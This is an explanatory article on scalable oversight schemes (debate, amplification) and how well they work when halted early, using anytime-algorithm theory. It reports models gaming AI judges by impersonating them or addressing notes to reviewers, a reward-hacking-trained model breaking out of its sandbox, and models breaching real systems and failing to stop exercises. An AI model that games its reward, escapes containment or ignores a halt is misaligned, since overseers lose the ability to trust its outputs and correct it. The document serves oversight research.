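# Oversight and amplification schemes that stay useful when halted at any point

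## What does it mean for an oversight procedure to be useful when halted?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Since about 2018, researchers have proposed several procedures for it, including debates between AI systems and recursively splitting hard questions into easier ones. They mostly judge these procedures by the results of a complete run, but a run may be halted. A halt is an outside decision to stop a procedure before its planned end and use what it has produced so far. A procedure that works well when completed may leave poor or misleading results when halted.

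*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an example in which the verdict depends on when the debate stops. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, argue before a human about where the human should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the human's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. If the debate was planned for six turns but someone stops it after these three, the human picks Alaska. In the fourth turn, Bob would have said that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which would have changed the choice back to Bali. Stopping after two turns would also have produced Bali, but from a human who had not thought about passports. The human may feel sure at every stage. For this reason, Irving and colleagues let a debate continue until one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind and resigns,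 rather than ending it when the judge feels ready to decide.

### The procedures

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks, or take in enough of them to tell good work from bad. Waiting several years to see how the economy responds to a policy would give real feedback, but far too slowly to train on. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, distinguish two things people want from a solution: a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy, and a mechanism that catches false statements while the model is in use. Debate can be used for either purpose.

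In a debate, two AI systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the transcript and picks a winner, and the game is zero-sum. Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting. The verdict can settle the question or serve as the reward that trains the debaters. After training, a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

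Amplification makes an overseer stronger by letting it split a question among many copies of an assistant and combine their answers. Christiano and colleagues call the human H, the assistant X, and the team they form Amplify^H(X). H receives a question, poses a fixed number of subquestions, gets an answer to each from X, and writes the final answer. Distillation then trains X to produce the slower team's answers directly. As X improves, the team gives better answers, which X then trains on. X begins by answering at random, so at first the team does about as well as H alone. In their tests, a hand-coded algorithm stood in for the human, and X learned five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers.

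Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. When no correct answers are available, another AI model can judge the outputs and supply the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI judge to train a model on competition-style mathematics problems. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, not for training. A weaker Gemini model voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes became the reward. The model in training soon learned judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. It inserted text that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through the run it was doing so in about 90% of its answers.

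### Three clocks

"Stopped early" can mean three different things with these procedures, because a halt can fall on three different clocks.

The halting point can be measured in turns within a single debate. When the debate stops, a judge can still read the transcript so far and give a verdict, as in the vacation example.

Another counts the expansion of a decomposition tree, which forms when an overseer splits a question into subquestions and those into further subquestions. A halt then leaves a partial answer, whose value depends on how the overseer reports it. In one of the toy tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, a function takes six binary digits and returns −1, 0 or 1, and the question asks for the sum of the function over every input that fits a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where each star can be either digit. Sixteen inputs fit this pattern. An overseer can set the leftmost star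 to 0 and then to 1, which gives two subquestions of eight inputs each. Suppose the halt comes when only one subanswer is back, and it is 5. The missing half must lie between −8 and 8, so if the subanswer is right, the total lies between −3 and 13. Reporting that range gives an imprecise but correct answer, while reporting only 5 gives no indication of how far off it might be.

The training clock counts the steps of a training run. Halting the run leaves a checkpoint, a saved state of the model that a developer could deploy. Developers save checkpoints throughout training, so earlier ones are usually available too.

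The clocks are nested, so they are easy to confuse. In the debate version of Kenton and colleagues' experiment, each training step contains a batch of short debates, each made of a solution and a critique. A developer short of money could end the training run early and keep an earlier checkpoint that had learned from full debates. The developer could also finish the run but drop the critique from every debate. The final checkpoint would then have all its planned training, but with a worse reward. This is the plain AI-judge set-up, where the judge hacking appeared.

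### Why anyone would stop early

An overseer may halt a procedure early simply to save computation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that removing the rebuttals from debates over programming and logic problems made no measurable difference to how well the judge did. A single critique gave most of the benefit for less computation. Where that holds, an overseer who stops after the critique loses little. Amplification also uses a lot of computation, about twice as much per question as ordinary supervised learning in the 2018 tests. A deadline can also force an early halt, as when the traveller has to book a flight before Bob has finished arguing.

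Budgets and deadlines are often known in advance, so an overseer with time for three turns can plan a three-turn debate. A halt prompted by suspicion comes without warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company saw signs of reward hacking in February 2026, during a reinforcement learning run for its Mythos Preview model. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task, and judge hacking is the form that works by fooling a judge. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour. In a halt like this, the newest checkpoint is the least trustworthy, so the halt's value depends on someone having kept an older one.

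Developers also halt training for safety. In July 2026 several OpenAI models breached the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a hold on its largest planned run. Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks after similar incidents. OpenAI paused training again in late September and said it expected to have to "hit pause" in future, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). It had resumed training by 24 October, when Reuters published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security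 overhaul* (2026).

These were pauses, which become halts only if someone decides to use what the run has produced so far. When a run is paused, nobody can be certain whether that will happen. The training team also cannot schedule training around pauses, because it does not control when they occur. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI set out in August, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert is a false positive, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot.

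### Four requirements

To call a procedure useful when halted is to ask for several things at once:

1. A valid output exists at every moment.
2. Quality does not fall as the procedure runs longer, either on average or on every single case (monotone improvement).
3. The overseer can tell, at the moment of the halt, how good the output is (recognisable quality).
4. The output is safe to use even if it is weak.

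In computer science, an anytime, or interruptible, algorithm always has a valid answer ready and can be expected to have a better one the longer it runs. Its opposite, a contract algorithm, needs to know its running time in advance and may return nothing useful if stopped sooner. Neither definition covers safety. No published study seems to measure a whole oversight scheme against all four requirements, so most of the evidence concerns one requirement on one clock.

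Valid output is the easiest of the four requirements to meet, since any checkpoint will answer questions, even one that answers at random. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, describes a small training run that meets this requirement and little else. Wang trained a language model with half a billion parameters on grade-school word problems, using rewards from a judge three times its size that had no answer key. Before training, the model solved 33% of 200 test problems and the judge accepted 68% of its answers. After 150 steps it solved 9%, and the judge accepted practically all of its answers. Accuracy never rose more than 1.5 percentage points above its starting value. A developer could have halted this run at any step and had a working model, but its quality fell while the judge's acceptance rate, the only figure visible without an answer key, rose. A developer who trusted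 that rate would have deployed the step-150 model, which is wrong nine times in ten. This was a tiny model with a weak judge. When Wang used a judge with seven billion parameters, the same model finished at 33%, where it had started, but acceptance still rose from 47% to 58%, so it was still a misleading measure of quality.

The wrong answers can look very much like right ones. Wang prints one from a somewhat larger model, for a problem in which three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The working is correct until the last line, which gives the total as 31 instead of 41, and the seven-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

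Training runs that improve first and decline later are more awkward, because they have a good moment to stop. In the AI-judge run of Kenton and colleagues, accuracy climbed to a peak of about 73% and then declined while the reward kept rising. They point out that nobody can identify the peak without correct answers. When they added a critic to argue against each solution, accuracy reached about 75% and stayed near that level as training continued. In this experiment, debate therefore came close to meeting the no-decline requirement over the course of training, and stopping too late mattered much less. Debate did not supply recognisable quality, since an overseer without an answer key still could not have known that accuracy was about 75%.

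Debate looks less steady on the turn clock. The vacation example violates the strict version of monotone improvement, in which quality must not fall on any single case. Verdicts could still improve on average, but even that is not guaranteed with AI judges. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), hearing a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge from about 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. The drop is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it may be partly due to chance.

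Safety and quality don't always go together. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who says that a question would take too long to settle and can defend that statement against the opponent. This result misleads nobody, but it is of little use to someone who wanted an answer. (They add that debate becomes worthless if pleading ignorance always wins.) A model can also be capable but unsafe. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. The model became strongly motivated to score well, and in simulated tests it tended to break out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and attack the systems outside. A checkpoint from a training run with severe reward hacking could have the same problem, and a test of accuracy alone would not reveal it.

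### Willingness to be halted

Whether an AI system complies with a halt is separate from whether the result at that point is useful. Research on safe interruptibility addresses compliance by looking for agents that learn neither to avoid interruption nor to seek it. A debater can stop when told to after turn three and still leave the judge with a wrong verdict. A model could also produce a good checkpoint at every step but act to prevent the next interruption.

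The incidents of summer 2026 bear mainly on whether a system is willing to stop, rather than on how useful its work is once halted. Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and that in several cases the models "failed to stop the exercise". The company had not yet established whether this was because they still believed the systems were simulated. Its account mentions no order to stop, so the models seem to have failed to stop unprompted rather than resisted a halt. The two questions are connected, because a system that expects a halt may act differently beforehand, which changes what is left when it stops.

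## What does the theory of anytime algorithms guarantee, and at what price?

The theory began with *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988), which describes a robot that must classify each object on a conveyor belt before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but the time available varies because the belt may speed up and objects arrive at irregular intervals. Dean and Boddy wanted algorithms that a scheduler can suspend and resume with almost no overhead, that return an answer whenever they stop, and whose answers improve "in some well-behaved manner" with time. They called these anytime algorithms.

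An algorithm's performance profile gives the expected quality of its output as a function of the running time allowed. Some profiles rise steadily, and some rise quickly and then flatten. Another stays at zero until a fixed moment and then jumps to its full value, so an algorithm with that profile suits a robot poorly when the time available varies a lot. Researchers now draw the same curves for language models. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) condenses a model's profile into a single number, the average quality of its output over a range of token budgets.

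In 1991 Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein distinguished interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms, which are often easier to design. A debate with a fixed number of turns is a contract algorithm, because a debater who knows there will be six turns can save a point for the sixth.

*Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) uses a conditional performance profile, which makes output quality depend on input quality as well as time. A debate judge needs this kind of profile because the verdict depends on both the judge's reading time and the quality of the transcript. Quality can mean the probability that an answer is right, its distance from the exact answer, or its level of detail. When it means level of detail, the answer is correct at every stage and only becomes more specific, like the range from −3 to 13 that an overseer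 could report for the half-finished sum.

Zilberstein's 1996 survey, *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, lists the properties that a designer should look for:

- **Measurable quality:** someone can determine precisely how good an answer is, if necessary afterwards and with the correct answer to hand.
- **Recognisable quality:** the system can determine this quickly while it is running.
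- **Monotonicity:** quality does not fall with more time or better input.
- **Consistency:** similar time and input give similar quality, so the profile is a reliable forecast.
- **Diminishing returns:** most of the improvement comes early.
- **Interruptibility:** the algorithm gives some answer whenever it stops.
- **Preemptibility:** a scheduler can pause the algorithm and resume it cheaply.

These properties are design goals, and an algorithm can have some without the others. In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, for example, quality was measurable but not recognisable.

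Requiring monotonicity on every question is unrealistic for language models, because a large model sometimes fails a question that a small one gets right. *Pyramid MoA* (2026) therefore requires monotonicity only on average. In its system, a small model answers first, and a router sends the questions it predicts the small model will get wrong to a larger model. Average quality stays the same or improves if and only if the larger model is at least as accurate as the small one on the questions it receives, though individual answers can still get worse.

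### Converting a contract algorithm

Russell and Zilberstein found a way to make any contract algorithm interruptible by running it with a budget of 1, restarting it with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeping the result of the last run that finished. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) restates the guarantee that, for a halt at any time t after the first run, the last finished run has a length of at least t/4.

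Runs of length 1, 2, 4, …, 2^k take 2^(k+1) − 1 in total. The worst moment for a halt is just before the run of length 2^k finishes, when the time is gone but the result is not yet available. The last finished run has length 2^(k−1), and

(2^(k+1) − 1) / 2^(k−1) = 4 − 1/2^(k−1),

which approaches 4 without reaching it. At that moment about half the time has gone on the unfinished run and a quarter on early runs that later ones replaced. The remaining quarter produced the answer.

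This factor is the acceleration ratio, or how much faster a computer would have to be for the interruptible version to match a contract run that knew the halting time. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that no schedule on one processor beats 4. The later proof by Bernstein and colleagues covers any number of processors and is short for one. Let H(k) be the total time up to the end of run k, with each run longer than the last, and let R be the schedule's ratio. Just before run k+2 finishes, the best result comes from run k+1, whose length is H(k+1) − H(k). So

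H(k+2) ≤ R × (H(k+1) − H(k)).

Let P(k) be the growth factor H(k+1)/H(k). Dividing both sides by H(k+1) gives P(k+1) ≤ R × (1 − 1/P(k)). Either P(k+1) ≥ P(k) for some k, in which case let x = P(k), or the growth factor falls at every step towards a limit x. In both cases R must be at least x²/(x − 1), which is smallest at x = 2, where it equals 4. Tripling the budgets instead of doubling them gives 4.5. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), doubling schedules are the only ones that reach 4, under very mild assumptions.

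More processors lower the price. With m of them, Bernstein and colleagues hand out runs in rotation, each (m+1)^(1/m) times as long as the one before, and prove that the best possible ratio is

(m+1)^((m+1)/m) / m.

The factor is 4 for one processor, about 2.6 for two and 1.4 for ten. It rises again when there are several questions to answer. For an overseer with one processor and two questions, who may have to answer either one when halted, it is 6.75. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) extended the proof to n problems on m processors.

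The factor of 4 also assumes that the halt comes at the worst possible moment. If the halt is equally likely at any moment, López-Ortiz and colleagues' formula for the average loss gives 3 for plain doubling. Making each run about 2.4 times as long as the last lowers the average to 2.9 but raises the worst case to 4.1, so there is little to gain. Some knowledge of when the halt will come should help more, and *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) studies schedules that use such predictions.

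### A debate that takes an hour

Suppose a full debate takes one hour, including the verdict, and shorter debates with fewer turns are possible. An overseer who fears a halt could start with a 7.5-minute debate and double the length each time up to the full hour. The debates would finish 7.5, 22.5, 52.5 and 112.5 minutes after the start.

| Halt after | One debate planned for an hour | Debates of 7.5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes in turn |
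|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | unfinished debate | unfinished debate |
| 20 minutes | unfinished debate | complete 7.5-minute debate |
| 50 minutes | unfinished debate | complete 15-minute debate |
| 60 minutes | complete one-hour debate | complete 30-minute debate |
| 110 minutes | complete one-hour debate | complete 30-minute debate |
| 115 minutes | complete one-hour debate | complete one-hour debate |

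The full debate now finishes after almost two hours instead of one, but a halt at 50 minutes leaves a shorter debate that both sides had planned to finish by then, rather than one cut off with a claim unanswered. If an hour is the shortest debate worth holding, the budgets become 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and a halt just before the end of the fifteenth hour leaves the four-hour debate. No schedule helps if the halt comes before the first run finishes, but the overseer can record the judge's own answer before the debate begins and use that.

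How much a quarter-length debate loses depends on the performance profile. The loss would probably be small in debates like those of Elasky and colleagues, where later turns added little. If the outcome depends on one late argument, the profile has the sudden jump that Dean and Boddy describe, and the overseer may have to wait up to four times as long for that argument.

### Interruptible parts, uninterruptible whole

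Combining two interruptible procedures does not always produce an interruptible whole. Suppose debaters can stop at any point and leave a readable transcript, and a judge can stop reading at any point and give a provisional verdict. If the overseer plans two hours of debate followed by an hour of judging, a halt after 90 minutes leaves a partial transcript and no verdict.

Starting the judge earlier helps with early halts but takes time from the debaters, and the best division depends on the total. Zilberstein works this out for two modules in sequence, where the first reaches quality 1 − e^(−at) after time t, the second reaches 1 − e^(−bt), and overall quality is the sum. The best plan for a total time T gives the first module

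(ln a − ln b + bT) / (a + b).

With a = 1 and b = 2, a one-hour plan allots about 0.44 hours to the first module, and a four-hour plan allots about 2.44. Two hours into the four-hour plan, the second module has not started, although a shorter plan would have finished by then. Zilberstein's remedy is to build the whole system as a contract algorithm and then convert it by doubling, which introduces the factor-of-4 slowdown.

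Finding the best way to divide computation time among the modules of a large system is computationally intractable in general. It becomes tractable when the modules form a tree, each module takes a limited number of inputs, and better input always gives better output. A decomposition tree can satisfy the first two conditions if no two branches share a subquestion. The third condition is doubtful for debate, because a more skilful argument for the wrong answer makes the transcript better written but may well lead to a worse verdict.

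### Keeping the best answer so far

The doubling guarantee is limited for oversight because it ensures that a run of a certain length has finished, and length indicates quality only if longer runs are at least as good as shorter ones. Bernstein and colleagues assume this for every problem, so the best finished result, which their converted algorithm returns, comes from the longest finished run. The assumption may not hold for debates, since Claude Sonnet 4 may have judged worse after hearing one.

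An overseer who doubts that more running time always improves the answer can save every answer and return the best one so far. Zilberstein's survey recommends this as a way to guarantee monotonicity, provided that quality is recognisable. A proof checker meets this condition because any proof it accepts is correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) contrasts such checkers with unit tests and AI judges, which accept some wrong answers. In scalable oversight, the overseer has only a weak judge and can keep only the answer that the judge rates highest, which may not be the best one.

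A small example shows how this can lower quality. A system produces a series of answers to the same question, and the overseer always keeps the one the judge scores highest. Each answer has a 60% chance of being correct, which earns a score of 7, a 30% chance of being plainly wrong, which earns a 3, and a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that appeals to the judge, which earns a 9. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the judge prefers the correct one three times in four. After N answers, the one kept is correct if none of them is an appealing mistake and at least one is correct, which has probability 0.9^N − 0.3^N.

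| Answers produced before the halt | Chance that the kept answer is correct | Average score of the kept answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 6.0 |
| 2 | 72% | 7.0 |
| 5 | 59% | 7.8 |
| 10 | 35% | 8.3 |
| 20 | 12% | 8.8 |

The overseer is much better off if the scheme halts after two answers than after ten, but the score rises from each row of the table to the next.

A judge that consistently overrates one kind of mistake does more damage than one that makes random errors. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) drew 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school mathematics questions, of which the model got 20.9% right on a single try. Choosing among the 32 with a perfect verifier raised accuracy to 77.2%. Flipping 10% of the verifier's verdicts at random cut this to 53.1%, flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%, and flipping half cut it to 21.1%. Random errors therefore removed almost all the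 benefit of choosing but did not push accuracy below that of a single try. Consistently overrating one kind of mistake can push it below. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a worst-case bound in which the shortfall from the best achievable result grows with the square root of N times the error of the scoring model, where N is the number of answers sampled.

The overseer can avoid the decline by asking the judge only to accept or reject, and choosing at random among the accepted answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for this rule. If an answer is correct with probability p, and the judge accepts correct answers at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f, then the chance of submitting a correct answer after N independent attempts is

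(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = τp and s = a + f(1 − p).

The chance of returning a correct answer never falls as N grows, and levels off at a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. With p = 60%, τ = 90% and f = 30%, it starts at 54%, reaches 72% after two attempts and can never pass 82%. It starts below 60% because the judge sometimes rejects a correct answer when no other is available, which matters a great deal if the process is halted early. Iyengar found this effect in an AI agent that fixes software bugs. With one attempt per bug, submitting only the fixes that an AI verifier rated at 0.5 or higher cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

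Even under this rule, more attempts can make the result less valuable if a wrong answer is worse than none. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program and subtracted up to eight for a faulty one that passed its tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they deducted nothing for computation, and for some weak models it was zero. Programs for easy problems tend to pass early, so one that passes only after many failures is probably for a hard problem and is more likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the probability that an accepted answer is false as (1 − α)ε/ρ, where α is the model's true accuracy on the problem, ε is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and ρ is the share of all answers that it accepts. If ε is 2%, an accepted answer is false about 18% of the time when the verifier accepts one answer in ten, and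 about 80% of the time when it accepts one in forty. An overseer who is halted and hands over an answer should therefore say how many attempts it took.

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) guarantees that 97 votes per decision keep the risk of selecting any invalid candidate in ten decisions below 5%, if the votes are independent and each invalid candidate has at most a one-in-three chance of being accepted in each vote. Good average accuracy does not establish that condition, and Iyengar's data on competition mathematics contradict it. A third of about 11,000 wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Moving from one vote to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of correct ones by less than 3%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra votes did help, by up to 4.8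 percentage points.

Some judges are good enough for the simple method of keeping the answer the judge rates best to work. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the gain from this method grew from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40. The final grader was another AI model, so part of the gain could come from both models favouring the same kinds of answers. A scorer that works on one kind of question can fail on another. Iyengar reports that keeping the top-scoring answer from one combined scorer gave 86–93% accuracy on the competition mathematics but only about 43% on the science questions, where a single judge's accept-or-reject vote gave 46–49%.

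The usual check on a judge, correlation with reference ratings, does not show how well it chooses between answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, but choosing by them captured only 21% of the gain from perfect choice. Much of the correlation came from prompts where all the answers were good or all were bad, which doesn't help in choosing between them. The judge also gave tied scores to two-thirds of the pairs. In a separate test on pairs, asking the judge to compare the two answers directly raised the captured share from 21% to 61%, so part of the problem was the scoring format.

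Iyengar's solution is to measure the judge on a pilot set of tasks with known answers, then calculate how many attempts and votes to use. The resulting plans came within a percentage point of the best choice in hindsight. For tasks that people cannot check, the pilot would have to use easier tasks, and judges' error rates change with difficulty. On the science questions, when Iyengar ignored this change, the forecast gain from extra votes was at least twice the real gain.

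## In theory, when can a debate be stopped early?

For some questions, a longer debate is worse than a shorter one. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model simple enough that the judge's belief can be calculated after every turn. In their "feature debate", the world consists of basic facts with numerical values, called features, and the answer depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. Each states an answer, then they take turns revealing one feature at a time, so a debate of N rounds has 2N turns. The judge starts with accurate prior probabilities, updates them correctly on each revealed feature and ends with an estimate of the answer. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins.

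Debaters in this model never lie about a feature, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge can check one feature. They can still choose which features to reveal, and the judge does not account for that choice.

Kovařík and Carey prove that N rounds of debate are enough if the answer depends on at most N features, because the honest debater can reveal one feature per round, whatever the opponent does. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error can reach its maximum in the worst case, and for some questions it averages half the maximum. These results apply to debates that run to their planned length. In a ten-round debate, the honest debater can leave the relevant features until the end, so a halt after three rounds may leave none of them revealed.

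### Questions that need every fact

Suppose a question depends on three true facts, and the judge hears them one by one. The table shows the judge's belief in the correct answer, which is "yes" in every row.

| Question | Chance of each fact being true | Before any fact | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all three true? | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Are all three true? | 5% | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 1 |
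| Is an odd number of them true? | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Is an odd number of them true? | 5% | 0.14 | 0.905 | 0.05 | 1 |

When the question is whether three facts are all true, stopping later is always better. If they are all true, the honest debater has to present all three, while the dishonest one only has to talk about something else. If each fact has an even chance of being true, a judge who has to pick the likelier answer still says "no" after one fact and is undecided after two. If the facts are less likely to be true, the judge can be 95% sure of the wrong answer until the last one is presented.

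The last row is worse for an overseer, because halting later can leave the judge with a worse answer. At first the judge expects none of the facts to be true, and zero is even. After one true fact the likeliest total is one, which is odd, and after two it is two, which is even. The correct answer is odd, so a halt after two facts leaves the judge further from the truth than a halt after one, or than no debate at all. The judge's confidence can't be used to detect this, because confidence in the likelier answer rises at each step, from 86% before the debate to 90.5% after one fact and 95% after two.

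Three true facts in a row occur here only once in 8,000 cases. If the judge heard the facts in a fixed order, hearing more of them would still improve its accuracy on average, so only the strict form of monotone improvement would fail. In a debate, the debaters choose the facts and the judge doesn't account for this, so its accuracy may not improve even on average.

### The advantage of speaking last

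For the same odd-or-even question, the result can depend heavily on who speaks last, as in a one-round debate where each side speaks once. If the honest debater speaks last, it can make sure the judge has heard exactly one of the three facts, and the judge's belief in the truth ends at 0.905. If the dishonest debater speaks last, the honest one does best to reveal something irrelevant, because revealing one of the three facts would let the opponent reveal another. The judge's belief then stays at 0.14.

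The results of the two speaking orders differ by about 0.77. Kovařík and Carey prove that the worst-case error is at least half of this difference, and they suggest reversing the order as a simple check. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. An outside halt also determines who spoke last, so an overseer who expects one could run the debate in both orders and compare the results, though this doubles the work.

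A small difference between the two speaking orders is little evidence that the judge's belief is accurate. If the question is whether three facts are all true, each has an even chance, and the right answer is "yes", a one-round debate ends with a belief of 0.25 whichever side speaks first. Real debates can also favour the first speaker through anchoring or framing, and trained debaters may learn to exploit the last turn if they know when it will come.

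### Independent evidence and a rule for stopping

Early stopping is much safer when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, such as questionnaires from different respondents. The odds of an answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so it adds a fixed amount to their logarithm. With logarithms to base 2, an argument of strength 1 doubles the odds, and

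final log-odds = starting log-odds + total strength for "yes" − total strength for "no".

The order of speaking no longer matters, and each debater simply uses its strongest arguments.

Kovařík and Carey derive a stopping rule from this sum. Suppose a debate has N planned rounds, n of them are over, and both sides present their strongest arguments first. If the losing debater's last argument had strength s, each of its N − n remaining arguments has strength s or less, so it can gain at most (N − n) × s. The leader never has to help the opponent, because it can always say something irrelevant. Once the lead is larger than (N − n) × s, the verdict cannot change and the overseer can stop the debate.

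Here is an example with six planned rounds and even starting odds.

| Round | Strength of the "yes" argument | Strength of the "no" argument | Lead for "yes" | Most that "no" can still gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |

The "no" side could still catch up after two rounds but not after three, so the overseer can stop halfway. The judge is then about 98% sure of "yes", and the remaining three rounds could lower this only to 94%.

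The rule guarantees that stopping early gives the same verdict as the full debate, but that verdict may itself be wrong. If the answer depends on at most 12 facts, six are still unrevealed, and each can lower the log-odds of "yes" by at most 0.5. The log-odds can therefore fall from 5.5 to no lower than 2.5, or 85% for "yes". If the answer depends on 20 facts, the 14 unrevealed ones could lower the log-odds to −1.5, or 26% for "yes". The overseer therefore needs some idea of how much evidence exists.

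The rule also works only if debaters make their strongest arguments first. Debaters who know how long the debate will last have no reason to do this, since only the total counts. They do have a reason if the debate might be halted early, because the judge may never hear an argument they save for later.

### Facts that matter less and less

Kovařík and Carey also bound the error for questions in which each feature matters less than the one before. The features lie between 0 and 1, and changing feature i by δ changes the answer by at most Lδ/2^i for some constant L (a Lipschitz condition). Each turn here reveals only one binary digit of a feature, which halves the range of values it could have.

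The honest debater can reveal a digit of feature 1, then a digit each of features 1 and 2, then of 1, 2 and 3, and so on. After n of these passes, which take N = n(n+1)/2 rounds, the error is at most

L × (n + 2) / 2^(n+1).

With L = 1, this bound gives 0.19 after 10 rounds, 0.06 after 21 and 0.006 after 55. Kovařík and Carey simplify it to L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. The simplified bound is too low for short debates. At 10 rounds it gives 0.125, but their proof supports only 0.19.

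The debater can follow this order whatever the length of the debate, so the bound holds whenever the debate stops. An overseer who knows L can also calculate the bound at that point. This comes close to an anytime algorithm with recognisable quality, although it's hard to see how anyone would find L for a question about something like economic policy.

Other questions let a dishonest debater stall. Kovařík and Carey add two features to a question: a problem so unlikely that the judge gives it no weight, and an equally unlikely fix. If both are present, the true answer stays the same. But when the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to 0 and recovers only when the honest debater reveals the fix. The passport in the vacation debate works in much the same way, with expedited service as the fix.

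The honest debater needs one turn to fix each problem, or k turns if the fix consists of k separate facts. A question that takes three turns without any problems takes eleven if there are two problems that need four facts each. If the debate stops while a problem is unanswered, the judge's estimate is 0, however well the debate was going before.

### Settling a dispute by checking one step

Debaters in these models can reveal only basic facts, whereas real debaters can make broad claims and then narrow the dispute. In Kovařík and Carey's example, two debaters argue over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat. One says that a brown patch is the dog's ear, the other says that it is a collar on a white cat, and they continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which the judge can check.

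Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) turn this idea into protocols with proofs in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation, and the judge needs far less. In one protocol, Alice claims to know the result of a long computation. She describes its state halfway through, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on the disputed half. Twenty rounds reduce a million-step computation to a single step, which the judge checks.

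If the debate stops after ten rounds, about a thousand steps remain in dispute and the overseer has no indication of who is right. The ten rounds are still useful, because the judge could settle the matter by checking only those steps.

Another of their protocols handles steps that need human judgement. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude those with clear flaws. For each study, she estimates the probability that a human would call it flawed. Bob can abort at any step that looks wrong. If Alice said 75% and Bob aborts, human raters look at that one study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. If Bob never aborts, Alice's final conclusion stands. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, provided small errors in the steps have a limited effect on the conclusion.

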